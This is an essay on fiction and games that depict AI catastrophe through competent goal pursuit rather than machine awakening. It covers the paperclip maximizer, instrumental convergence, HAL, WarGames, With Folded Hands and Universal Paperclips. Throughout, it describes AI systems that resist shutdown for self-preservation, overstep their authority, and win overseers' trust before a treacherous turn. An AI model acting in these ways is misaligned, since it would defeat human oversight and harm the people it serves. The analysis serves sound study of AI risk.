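# Fiction and games that depict AI catastrophe without machine awakening

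## What is an AI catastrophe without a machine awakening?

Most well-known stories about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) follow an awakening plot, in which a machine becomes conscious or self-aware and turns on the people who made it. Skynet, the military computer network of the *Terminator* films, is the standard example. In *Terminator 2*, the United States hands Skynet its strategic defence on August 4, 1997. The network learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet launches nuclear missiles at Russia so that Russia will fire back at the United States.

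A smaller group of works depicts catastrophe without a machine awakening. It includes short stories, the browser game *Universal Paperclips*, scenarios with dated events written by people who work on AI safety, and entries to public contests. In these works the disaster comes from competent goal pursuit: a system does harm because it is effective at reaching a goal, whether or not it feels anything. The usual model is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people.

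### Feeling, acting and being clever

Philosophers use "consciousness" in several ways, but a rough definition is enough for sorting plots. A being is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. Self-awareness, which Skynet gains, is a being's grasp of itself as a separate thing. Sentience is the capacity to sense and feel, including pleasure and pain. Autonomy, which concerns behavior, is the capacity to act independently and to set or change one's own goals.

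In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and deliberately leaves out any judgement about which ends are worth having. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, defines a superintelligence in the brief for its *Superintelligence Imagined* contest (2024) as a system that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want.

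A plot can have sentience, autonomy, intelligence or misalignment without the others. A household robot that suffers in silence and harms nobody has sentience but no misalignment. A space probe that picks its own destinations and feels nothing has autonomy without sentience (psychologists have run experiments that separate the two). A tyrant's brilliant and perfectly obedient weapon has intelligence without misalignment, and it can still cause a catastrophe. Misalignment also requires very little intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told a conference in 2016 that an AI run amok would probably look less like the Terminator than like the overeager broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life, as Conn (2016) reported in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*. The broom fetches water as instructed but does not stop.

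### Where the paperclips came from

Bostrom (2003) introduced the paperclip example almost in passing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. One difference is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might serve humanity with no desire to revolt or "liberate" itself. It might also have making paperclips as its sole goal and resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. The next item on the list leaves open whether such a mind would be conscious, referring to its conscious life "if it has one". The earliest full text therefore already treats neither revolt nor consciousness as necessary.

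Bostrom later used the example to describe an accident. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. By the definition above, the machine is only half autonomous, because it makes its own plans and acts on its own initiative but will not revise its goal.

The idea reached general readers in 2014 through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) opened with the possibility that a superintelligence whose goal was merely to make more paperclips might end humanity, and credited Bostrom with the thought experiment. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an Oxford University Press interview about the book, Bostrom said such a machine might kill people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer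 paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms that could be made into paperclips.

Yudkowsky also has a claim to the invention. In a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky said "As far as I know, it's me", and added that it could still be Bostrom. Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making infinitely many paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list on March 11, 2003, and Bostrom presented the paper at a conference that opened in late July. Since people write conference papers months ahead, these dates do not settle who thought of it first.

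Yudkowsky says the paperclip example was a reply to the argument that humans have no business constraining minds smarter than their own, because whatever those minds create will be worthwhile. He answered that such a mind might end up with a more or less random utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), and that the highest-scoring outcome might happen to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. In retellings, this became a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. Yudkowsky objects to that version. He argues that the first general AI will come out of a research laboratory that set out to build one, just as the first airplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. He also argues that the people in that laboratory, at Google for example, will not be foolish enough to ask for paperclips, even if a script needs a character who would. Bostrom's 2003 text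 also contains no factory owner and no order for paperclips.

### Why a very intelligent machine might do something so pointless

The thought experiment rests on two claims, which Bostrom put in their usual wording in 2012. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence, high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The reasoning is that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the name compares intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

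In the MIRI conversation, Yudkowsky imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers human civilization a fortune for every paperclip it manufactures. People would find excellent ways to make paperclips, but they would also go on growing food, doing research and defending themselves, because all of that helps them keep making paperclips. A machine with paperclips as its final goal could follow the same plans without being paid. Yudkowsky then reduces the machine to two questions of fact: how many paperclips will result from a course of action, and which course of action will result in the most? Any system that keeps working out the answer to the second question and acting on it is a paperclip maximizer, and nothing in that process requires it to wake up.

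Many people find it hard to accept that a superhuman intelligence could have a goal like maximizing paperclips. A reader commenting on the Oxford University Press interview wrote that none would, because the goal is not even remotely intelligent. The physicist David Deutsch, in Harris's summary, expects AIs to be something like humanity's descendants, who will inherit human values and improve on them. Bostrom answers the stronger forms of this objection by arguing that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being who understood them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. Yudkowsky concedes that humans may well change their values as they grow smarter, and holds only that a paperclip maximizer is not that sort of agent.

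Both replies defend a possibility. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, and that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The thesis also does not imply that the AI systems people actually build will have alien goals. Showing that would take separate evidence about how these systems acquire goals, so a story can be consistent with the thesis and still be a poor forecast.

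The instrumental convergence thesis explains why the harmless-sounding goal ends in disaster. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The simplest instrumental goal is staying in operation. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess while switched off, so it should try to avoid being switched off. Omohundro reports that some very smart people strongly dispute this argument.

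A program can have reason to preserve itself without fearing death. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel. Almost everyone has good reason to file a tax return, Bostrom points out, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do so. A program that can copy itself may also have little reason to preserve any particular copy, so long as something with the same goal carries on.

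Keeping the same goal is instrumental, since a machine that stopped valuing paperclips would make fewer of them. Gathering matter and energy is also instrumental. Giving the machine a modest target may not make it much safer. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, describes an agent that has to make only ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always become a little more certain that there are ten, so it scores more checking above stopping and could use up a planet on checking. This assumes that the agent values only the chance of having met its target, which a builder might well avoid.

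### Asking for the wrong thing, and learning the wrong thing

A machine can come to have a harmful goal in two ways, which make for different stories. The first is that people specify the goal badly. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being useful, so it answers questions, shows a delightful personality and makes money. Once it is more capable, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. The AI understands its goal correctly, but the goal was a rough stand-in for what the sponsor wanted, and it produced acceptable behaviour only while the AI was weak.

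People may also ask for the right thing while the machine learns something else. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until it behaves well on the cases they try, rather than writing out its goals line by line. Suppose they train a cleaning robot in a building where the dirty rooms always have their doors open. A robot that has learned to clean dirty rooms will score the same as one that has learned to clean rooms with open doors, and nobody will notice the difference until a dirty room has its door shut. *The Flaw in the Paperclip Maximizer Thought Experiment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case in which a man, John, makes requests of a machine, Mary. Through some quirk of her design and training data, Mary likes making paperclips. She makes mountains of them when John asks for ten, and still makes paperclips when he asks for a million dollars.

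AI safety researchers call a badly specified goal outer misalignment and a wrongly learned goal inner misalignment. Yudkowsky's original point was about inner misalignment, but most retellings are about outer misalignment. Because of this confusion, the Alignment Forum's glossary entry was renamed *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, since no one would think an engineer had asked for squiggles. Storytellers prefer the badly specified goal because it gives them a culprit, a foolish wish and a moral, whereas a goal that goes wrong in training gives them no scene in which someone makes the mistake.

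### Three questions to put to a plot

The difference between an awakening plot and competent goal pursuit comes down to three questions:

1. Does the plot need the machine to become conscious?
2. Does the harm follow from a goal that the machine was given or learned?
3. Does the machine do harm by succeeding?

The word "need" matters in the first question because a machine in a story may be conscious without its consciousness causing the catastrophe. The test is whether the catastrophe would still happen if the awakening were removed from the plot. A sudden change in behaviour is not enough to count as an awakening. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. This could look just like an awakening from outside, but the only change is in how much the machine can get away with.

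The third question rules out malfunctions, such as the same excerpt's examples of a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone that fires on civilians. Those are errors of judgement, and smarter systems make fewer of them. But a system with a goal like the sponsor's happiness becomes more dangerous as it gets smarter.

For the paperclip machine, the answers are no, yes and yes. For Skynet, as *Terminator 2* tells it, the first answer is yes, because the network becomes self-aware, its operators therefore try to shut it down, and the war follows. The second is no, because nobody built or trained Skynet to exterminate people. On the third, Skynet succeeds at staying switched on but fails completely at defending the country. Omohundro's chess machine also has reason to resist being switched off, but its reason is to keep playing chess, and the film shows no such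 further goal for Skynet.

Even Skynet is not a clear case of machine awakening. In the 1984 film *The Terminator*, the soldier Kyle Reese says only that the defence computers "got smart" and saw all humans as a threat, not just the ones on the other side. A viewer going only by that speech could read Skynet as a threat-removal system that defined threats too broadly, which would make it the same kind of case as the paperclip machine.

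Many works give mixed answers like this, and what Bostrom calls "good-story bias" probably contributes. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that novels and films can explore only entertaining scenarios, which usually need humanlike protagonists and a struggle long enough for complications. He thinks a scenario in which nothing unusual happens until everybody is suddenly dead is far likelier than a war against robots, but it has neither of these. Two prizewinners in the Future of Life Institute contest handle this problem differently. In the graphic novel *ZARA MARS*, the captain of a spaceship talks with its sentient superintelligence about misaligned values and rogue AI, though much of the danger they discuss does not depend on sentience. In Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, television writers have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season, and one of their examples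 is a paperclip maximizer adapted to chess. The machine stays offstage, and all the arguments are between people.

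## Which earlier stories put the danger in the machine's instructions?

The broom that Yudkowsky compared to an AI run amok comes from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a ballad that Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote in 1797. While his master is out, an apprentice orders an old broom to fetch water from the river for a bath. The broom works very fast, and once the tub and all the bowls are full, the apprentice finds that he has forgotten the word that would stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves get up and carry water. The flood ends only when the master comes home and sends the broom back to its corner.

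In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and it floods the house because he can't make it stop. The spell brings the broom to life, but the flood doesn't depend on its having a mind, since a pump with no off switch would flood the house just as well. The three-question test therefore gives the same result for the broom as for the paperclip machine: the plot doesn't need it to become conscious, the harm follows from its errand, and it does harm by succeeding. Goethe also noticed how easily a frightened person misreads such a thing, and he has the apprentice accuse the broom of malice and shudder at the look on its face.

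### Factories that keep delivering

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (*Galaxy*, November 1955) has the same plot on the scale of an economy. During a world war, engineers build a network of automatic factories to keep the population supplied. The factories find their own raw materials, make and deliver the goods, and repair themselves. Five years later the survivors want to run their own production again, but the factories keep delivering and using up the materials people would need.

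Much of the story is about how hard it is to communicate with the factories. The survivors destroy a delivery, and the truck radios its factory and unloads an identical one. They act disgusted with the milk, and the truck hands them a checklist of possible complaints. In the blank space they write that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", hoping that a meaningless complaint will get past the checklist. It does, and the factory sends a machine that can hold a conversation but can't think in concepts, so nobody can persuade it that the factories should close. The survivors then set neighbouring factories fighting over scarce resources. In the ruins of one, they discover that it has been firing out metal seeds that will grow into miniature factories.

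Nothing wakes up in "Autofac". A factory with orders to deliver goods can't deliver them if somebody shuts it down or takes its ore, so defending and copying itself are instrumental goals in the sense that Omohundro and Bostrom later described. Dick wrote in 1976 that the story came from the idea that fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things, but the plot works without that instinct. Of the older stories, it is probably the closest to the paperclip maximizer, and, as in that thought experiment, the product was once useful.

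### Orders to keep people safe

The instruction in Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) is much kinder. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which they call their Prime Directive. A single great brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all. They tell the main character, Underhill, who sells robots, that they have already eliminated unhappiness on many other worlds.

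The humanoids take over politely and, for the most part, legally. They offer every household a free trial. They ask Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for their service, suggest that he consult his own lawyer, and deposit money at the bank to cover their local obligations. The bank then refuses him any more credit. When he runs a stop light, a humanoid helping the police catches up with him and explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Later they forbid anything that might hurt anybody, including suicide, and operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. Underhill, who had enjoyed mending a screen door with his own hammer and nails, ends the story sitting with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

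The humanoids never break their directive, but when its parts conflict, they put guarding people ahead of obeying them. When Underhill shouts at one of them to get out of his office, it stands there watching him, lays the form on his desk and leaves when it has finished. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on robot stories, compares the directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which make this ranking explicit by requiring a robot to obey people except where obedience would let a human come to harm. Asimov started from nearly the same rule but was much more optimistic that people would want to live under a machine that followed it. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers that manage the world economy quietly push their human opponents out of influential jobs for the good of humanity, and his robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, approves.

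Williamson also put a badly made robot in the story. Underhill sells household androids, and his own crashes the crockery and clears away a dinner that nobody has eaten. It is too incompetent to endanger anyone, whereas the humanoids are dangerous because they do their job well, which is the subject of the test's third question. They would be just as dangerous whether or not the brain on Wing IV is conscious.

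A refugee named Sledge built the humanoids after a war made possible by his own discoveries destroyed his planet. He made sure that no human could ever tamper with them, so now he can't stop them. Williamson said in 1991 that the feeling behind the story probably came from his childhood on a remote ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib too long. He felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. The story soon reached a mass audience when NBC adapted it for its radio series *Dimension X* in 1950. Williamson's novel-length reworking, *The Humanoids*, softened the ending, and Kirkus Reviews calls it the more hopeful of the two.

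Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) took a similar idea to a family audience and earned more than $500 million in cinemas. Humanity has left a polluted Earth for a cruise through space on a ship steered by a machine called AUTO. Early in the voyage, the head of the company that runs everything decided that the clean-up of Earth had failed and ordered the autopilots to take control and never return. Almost 700 years later, a probe brings back a living plant, which proves that people could go home. When the captain wants to turn round, AUTO replies that they will survive on the ship, tries to get rid of the plant and locks him in his cabin.

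AUTO is following an order that was reasonable given the information available at the time, and nobody with the authority to cancel it is still alive. It has no ambition to rule. The answers are again no, yes and yes, although the harm is milder than extinction, since the passengers have grown too heavy and too comfortable to walk. The machine that awakens in the film is its hero, WALL-E, a rubbish compactor who has developed curiosity, loneliness and a taste for musicals over centuries of working alone. Those qualities save everybody.

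### HAL's two sets of orders

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001* (1968), is harder to classify because the character's creators gave different accounts of why it kills. In the film, HAL reports a fault in an antenna and seems to be wrong. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, then refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying the mission is too important for him to jeopardize.

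One explanation is that HAL had conflicting orders to report information accurately and to hide the real purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. Most filmgoers first heard this in the 1984 sequel, *2010*, where HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, says that "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie". The explanation was already in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, which he wrote alongside the film. The LitCharts guide to the novel describes the same conflict between truth and concealment pushing HAL into errors. In the novel, HAL might still have coped if the crew had not threatened to disconnect it, which HAL regarded as death.

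Stanley Kubrick, the film's director, gave a different answer. In a 1969 interview quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, he said HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible.

These accounts give different results on the test. Clarke's 1982 sequel novel gives the bluntest version of the first: if the crew were dead, HAL could keep the secret without lying, because there would be nobody left to deceive. Here HAL pursues its goals competently, looking for a plan that satisfies all its instructions and finding one. In Kubrick's account, the plot requires HAL to have feelings, the harm follows from wounded pride, and HAL is failing at its job when it kills. The 1968 novel falls somewhere between, since the orders cause the errors but fear of death causes the murders. None of the three is strictly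 an awakening plot, because HAL talks freely and appears conscious from its first scene, and what changes later is its state of mind.

A machine can also kill its crew without being misaligned, by following orders. In *Alien* (1979), the science officer, Ash, turns out to be an android with secret instructions to bring back an alien life form and treat the crew as expendable. The company that owns the ship intended these instructions, and the danger comes from Ash following them.

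### Playing to win

In *WarGames* (1983), more than a fifth of American missile crews fail to launch during a surprise drill, not knowing that the order isn't real. The government replaces them with a computer that has spent years simulating World War III to learn the best strategy. A teenager, David Lightman, dials into it by accident while looking for unreleased video games and picks one called Global Thermonuclear War. He hangs up, but the computer keeps playing. When David later asks whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is. Its goal is to win the game, so it feeds the generals signs of a Soviet attack and starts working out the missile launch codes.

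The computer is called Joshua, after its programmer's dead son, and it has a voice, but the plot would work without either. The harm follows from the machine's goal of winning, and achieving that goal would mean nuclear war. At the end, David gets Joshua to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win. It then runs through every nuclear strategy it knows, finds the same result, and concludes that the only winning move is not to play. Its goal is still to win, though audiences tend to remember the ending as a change of heart. If one of those strategies had worked, the same reasoning would have led Joshua to launch.

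The game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) has the bleakest version. Sony had sold more than 20 million copies by late 2021. The player controls a hunter in a far future where machines roam the wilderness, and she gradually discovers how the old world ended. In the 2060s, Ted Faro's company sold armies robots that could build more of themselves and, when fuel ran short, run on plants and animals. Faro advertised them as impossible to hack and left no back door. A fault then cut one swarm off from its commanders. It went on fighting, refuelling and multiplying, and engineers worked out that it would consume all life on Earth in little more than a year, far sooner than anyone could break its encryption.

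The answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes, but the third is mixed. The test is supposed to rule out malfunctions, and a glitch started the disaster. However, the glitch only removed the people who could have called the robots off. After that, the swarm did only what its designers had built it to do well, and a less capable product would have broken down.

In the game, the scientists who fail to stop the swarm build another AI, GAIA, to restore life after everyone is dead, and they deliberately give it the capacity to care. Centuries later, an unexplained signal turns GAIA's subordinate programs into independent, self-aware beings. One of these, HADES, was built to wipe out a failed ecosystem so that GAIA could start again. It can talk, and it becomes the villain the player fights. The game therefore attributes the end of the old world to machines competently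 pursuing a goal, and the threat to the new one partly to an awakening.

### Why the machines acquire personalities

Mixed cases like these are common, and the drafts of *2001* show how one developed. In an early version, the computer, then called Athena, refuses to let Bowman leave the ship to recover a drifting antenna because "Directive 15" forbids leaving the ship unattended. By the time he has reprogrammed the computer, the antenna has drifted further away. When another astronaut dies while coming out of hibernation, Athena announces that he must be replaced with a spare unit. Athena is a good comic bureaucrat, and much closer to Goethe's broom than HAL is. It would be difficult to build a film around such a character, because once the audience understands the rule, there is little more to learn about it.

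HAL gives an audience far more to wonder about, including whether it is lying, hurt or sorry. As Bowman removes its memory units one by one, it pleads with him, regresses into something like childhood and sings a song. The American Society of Cinematographers' *Filming 2001* calls HAL the ship's sixth personality and describes it as going off "the neurotic deep end". In *2010*, HAL's orders are to blame, which ought to make it seem less like a person, but even there Chandra adds a psychiatric diagnosis, that HAL became paranoid.

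Pixar treated AUTO the opposite way, with a similar effect. AUTO has almost no personality, and its flat voice comes from Apple's speech software. But the animators gave it a single glowing red eye like HAL's, set in a ship's wheel that drops from the ceiling and looms over the captain. A viewer who missed the scene with the old order would still know that AUTO was the villain. The film needs an opponent the captain can physically fight, and a dead executive's standing instruction can't fill that role.

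Blame is also part of the attraction. Dennett (1996) argued in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that a being can be morally responsible only if it has higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue, the chess computer of the time, showed little of this. The title's question makes sense for HAL, because Clarke and Kubrick gave it an inner life that might meet this condition, but not for an autofac. In a story about a machine like an autofac, only people can be guilty, and often, as with Sledge, they meant well.

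Dihal, a Cambridge scholar of AI in fiction, traces the humanlike machine to people's hopes for the technology. Dihal argues that a machine would need humanlike qualities to be a perfect companion or servant, and that the same qualities would let it choose not to serve. This explains rebellious robots well, but it does not fit Williamson's humanoids, which want only to serve. In stories where obedience is the problem, the characters get the servants they hoped for and discover that they were wrong to want them.

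### How common are rebellions?

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope for a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope for a life without work goes with the fear of becoming obsolete. The hope that AI will gratify people's desires goes with the fear that people will no longer need one another. The hope that AI will give its owners power over others goes with the fear that it will turn against its owners, which Cave and Dihal call "uprising".

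Rebellion is therefore one of four main fears in this survey. The survey classifies plots without giving the share in which machines rebel, so it can't settle whether rebellion is the most common story. It also has no separate category for machines that do harm by obeying. "With Folded Hands" and *WALL-E* seem to belong with obsolescence, because their machines do everything and leave people idle, although the passengers in *WALL-E* finally go home and start to rebuild. The computer in *WarGames* nearly destroys its owners without turning against them, and it doesn't fit any category well.

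The films that scholars choose as typical mostly feature machines with minds. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) applies the four pairs to popular cinema and names six prominent films: *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* and its sequel, *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Minority Report*. All but *Minority Report*, where the predictions come from human psychics, have artificial beings with minds. Six hand-picked films can't show how often the plot occurs, but they are decent evidence of what comes to mind when someone thinks of AI in the cinema.

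The rebellion plot also became established early. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial servants rise up against their masters, as the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* recounts. Dihal connects such plots with slavery, arguing in a chapter discussed in Reviews in History that they have little to do with the technology and echo much older accounts of "intelligent people being used as tools". This helps to explain why uprisings so often involve an awakening. A revolt is more satisfying when the rebels have a grievance, and only something that can feel or want can have one.

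Three recent films suggest that both plots are still in use. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) uses the awakening plot. Its villain, the Entity, began as an American cyberweapon, and the previous film in the series describes it as having become self-aware. In this film it takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one by one and plans to wait out the war in a secure data vault. As with Skynet, the script could drop the word "self-aware" with little effect on the action, but the two *Mission: Impossible* films give hardly any other reason for the weapon to have stopped serving its owners.

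The danger in *Mercy* (2026) doesn't depend on a machine awakening. A detective accused of murdering his wife has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an artificial judge, or the court will execute him. The judge does the job the city gave it. The film falls short on the third question because the danger is that the judge will convict an innocent man, and a better judge would make that mistake less often.

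*Tron: Ares* (2025) combines both plots and reverses their usual moral. A weapons company builds the program Ares as an expendable soldier, but he develops feelings, disobeys his maker and becomes the hero. The company's head then orders Ares's deputy, Athena, to get the code that would let programs live permanently in the physical world, by any means necessary. Athena never wakes up as Ares does. She follows the order and kills her maker's mother when the mother gets in the way.

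## How does Universal Paperclips make its player pursue the goal?

*Universal Paperclips* has its player act as the machine, whereas viewers of *WALL-E* or *WarGames* see the obedient machine from outside and usually side with whoever is trying to stop it. Frank Lantz, a game designer and the director of New York University's Game Center, released *Universal Paperclips* as a free browser game on October 9, 2017. The game opens with zero paperclips and a button marked "Make Paperclip". A player who finishes it has turned all the matter in the universe into paperclips.

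*Universal Paperclips* is an incremental game, also called a clicker or idle game, in which the player makes numbers grow ever faster. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) uses a definition from the designer Alexander King. Under this definition, an incremental game has at least one number, which rises with little or no effort and which the player can spend to make it rise faster. Tyler Glaiel's *Number* (2013) consists almost entirely of these elements.

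The genre began partly as a joke. In 2010 the game scholar Ian Bogost made *Cow Clicker* to ridicule the Facebook games of the time. Players got a cow they could click once every six hours, and each click raised their click count. More than 50,000 people played it in the first few months, many of them without irony. In 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a history of the paperclip game, Lantz recalls thinking of ways to make *Cow Clicker* more fun, and Bogost replying that this would defeat the point.

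Lantz started his own clicker to teach himself the programming language JavaScript. He expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months, according to Wired. He chose the theme after the genre. He had been following the debate about AI safety, and he told GamesBeat in *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* that anyone playing a clicker already knows what it is like to be "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal".

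### Earning the humans' trust

In the first stage, the player sells paperclips to pay for making more. Each one uses an inch of wire and initially sells for 25 cents, and lowering the price increases demand. For about five dollars, the player can buy an AutoClipper, which makes paperclips automatically, so clicking matters less and less. This stage is much like *Lemonade Stand* (1979), a business game in which the player runs a child's drinks stall. Schmalzer points out that *Lemonade Stand* opens with "Hi!" and names the town, while Lantz's game opens with a one-line welcome after a command prompt like those on old computers.

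At 2,000 paperclips the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled" appears, and the player can start adding computing power. Processors produce operations, which the player spends on most improvements, and memory limits how many operations the machine can hold. Each new processor or unit of memory uses one point of trust from the machine's human supervisors. According to the players' wiki on Fandom, the player earns points at 3,000 paperclips, 5,000, 8,000, 13,000, 21,000 and so on. Each target is the sum of the two before it, so a player who only makes paperclips has to make far more of them for each new point.

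The player can earn trust faster by doing the humans favours. When the memory is full, idle operations turn into creativity, which can be used to produce a limerick, some work on geometry problems and a piece of music described with the line "Daisy, Daisy, give me your answer do". HAL sings that song in *2001* while Bowman disconnects it. In the game, the piece earns one point of trust. So does Coherent Extrapolated Volition, named after Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It also makes four bigger favours available. World peace earns 12 points, a solution to global warming 15, a cure for cancer 10 and a cure for male baldness 20. The baldness cure also requires the fewest operations, so a player who is short of memory will probably choose it first without giving it much thought. After that, the player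 can give the supervisors money, starting at $500,000 and doubling with each gift.

The player uses 100 points of trust to release the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The drones come from a marketing project that used "neuro-resonant frequencies" on shoppers. After their release, the game displays messages that all of Earth's resources are available for making paperclips and that the machine has obtained full autonomy. The player then has no further use for the humans' trust.

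Lantz told PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that the plan from the beginning was for the machine to do amazing things to prove its loyalty, then throw all of it "under the bus" as soon as it could. This is the treacherous turn from Bostrom's book, except that Bostrom's AI behaves well because it is waiting for its chance, while a first-time player can't be waiting for the HypnoDrones, which appear on the list of projects only late in the stage. The player has just been buying the next useful thing. "Full autonomy" changes only the machine's power over Earth. It isn't an awakening, because the machine had the same goal when it was writing limericks.

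### The Earth as raw material

In the second stage, money and customers stop mattering. A new line shows the available matter as 6.00 octillion (6 × 10²⁷) grams, which is about the mass of the Earth. The game doesn't break this figure down, so it presumably includes the oceans, the cities and everybody in them.

Schmalzer has a good explanation for what is missing. The numbers in *Universal Paperclips* represent the machine's own picture of the world, which contains only what helps it make paperclips, whereas those in *Lemonade Stand* are a human manager's information about a business. Even in the first stage, people appear only as a percentage of demand, a supply of money and a stock of trust. Once they stop affecting production, they disappear from the screen. Schmalzer finds it unclear what happens to humanity when the drones go out. An essay in Vice assumes that the player turns people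 into paperclips along with everything else, which must be right, since the player has to use up all six octillion grams of matter. The essay also raises the questions of what a world with a 30,000% demand for paperclips would look like and whether its people would have paperclip houses and paperclip religions, which the game doesn't answer.

In this stage, the player balances a supply chain. Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones make it into wire, factories make the wire into paperclips, and solar farms power them all. The player now buys these machines with paperclips. One screen reproduced by 50 Years of Text Games shows 2,296 harvester drones gathering 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. At that rate, they would take about 39,000 years to consume the Earth. Players finish it far sooner, because one of the next upgrades makes every drone a thousand times more effective and a later one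 makes each added drone raise the output of all the others. Lantz told GamesBeat that human brains aren't designed to understand exponential growth intuitively, and that a good clicker lets people "feel the weight" of it.

Good players also spend a lot of time not making paperclips. One strategy in a Fandom guide is to buy no AutoClippers until a long series of computing projects is complete. In the second stage, the guide at one point recommends setting 95% of the drones to thinking instead of working. Computing power is an instrumental goal here, in the sense that Omohundro and Bostrom described, and players learn its value by falling behind without it. But Lantz decided how useful computing power would be in the game. Playing it can help someone understand why a machine might gather power before doing what it was made for, but it isn't evidence that a real one would.

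### Probes that change their minds

When the Earth is used up, the player takes the factories apart and launches probes that copy themselves. Each launch uses 100 quadrillion paperclips. The player divides a limited number of points, again called trust, among eight abilities, including speed, exploration, copying, fighting and resistance to hazards such as dust and radiation. For a long time the share of the universe explored stays at 0.000000000000%.

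What matters in this stage is whether the probes copy themselves faster than they disappear. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the game's own formulas. Suppose the player launches 1,000 probes, and in each round every ten probes build one more. If 4% of the probes disappear per round, the swarm grows by 6%, and after *t* rounds it numbers 1,000 × 1.06^*t*. Here is what happens at that loss rate and at two higher ones:

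| Probes lost per round | Net change per round | Swarm after 150 rounds | Swarm after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +6% | 6.25 million | 20 octillion |
| 9% | +1% | 4,400 | 21 million |
| 11% | −1% | 220 | none |

Losses of 9% instead of 4% leave the player with about a thousand billion billion times fewer probes, and losses of 11% soon leave none. This is why Fandom's guide recommends putting most early points into copying and hazard protection, and leaving exploration of the universe for later.

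Some of the lost probes are still flying but have undergone "value drift", meaning they no longer care about paperclips. The game calls them drifters. Giving the probes more trust makes them more capable but also makes drift more likely. If drift accounts for one of the four percentage points lost each round in the first row of the table, the number of drifters will settle at about a sixth of the number of loyal probes, however large the swarm becomes. After 150 rounds there will be just over a million drifters, even if they never copy themselves. In the real game, the player can start arming the probes against drifters once there are a million of them. Losing one probe in a hundred to drift seems tolerable when there are a thousand probes, but the same rate produces a hostile army of drifters when there are millions.

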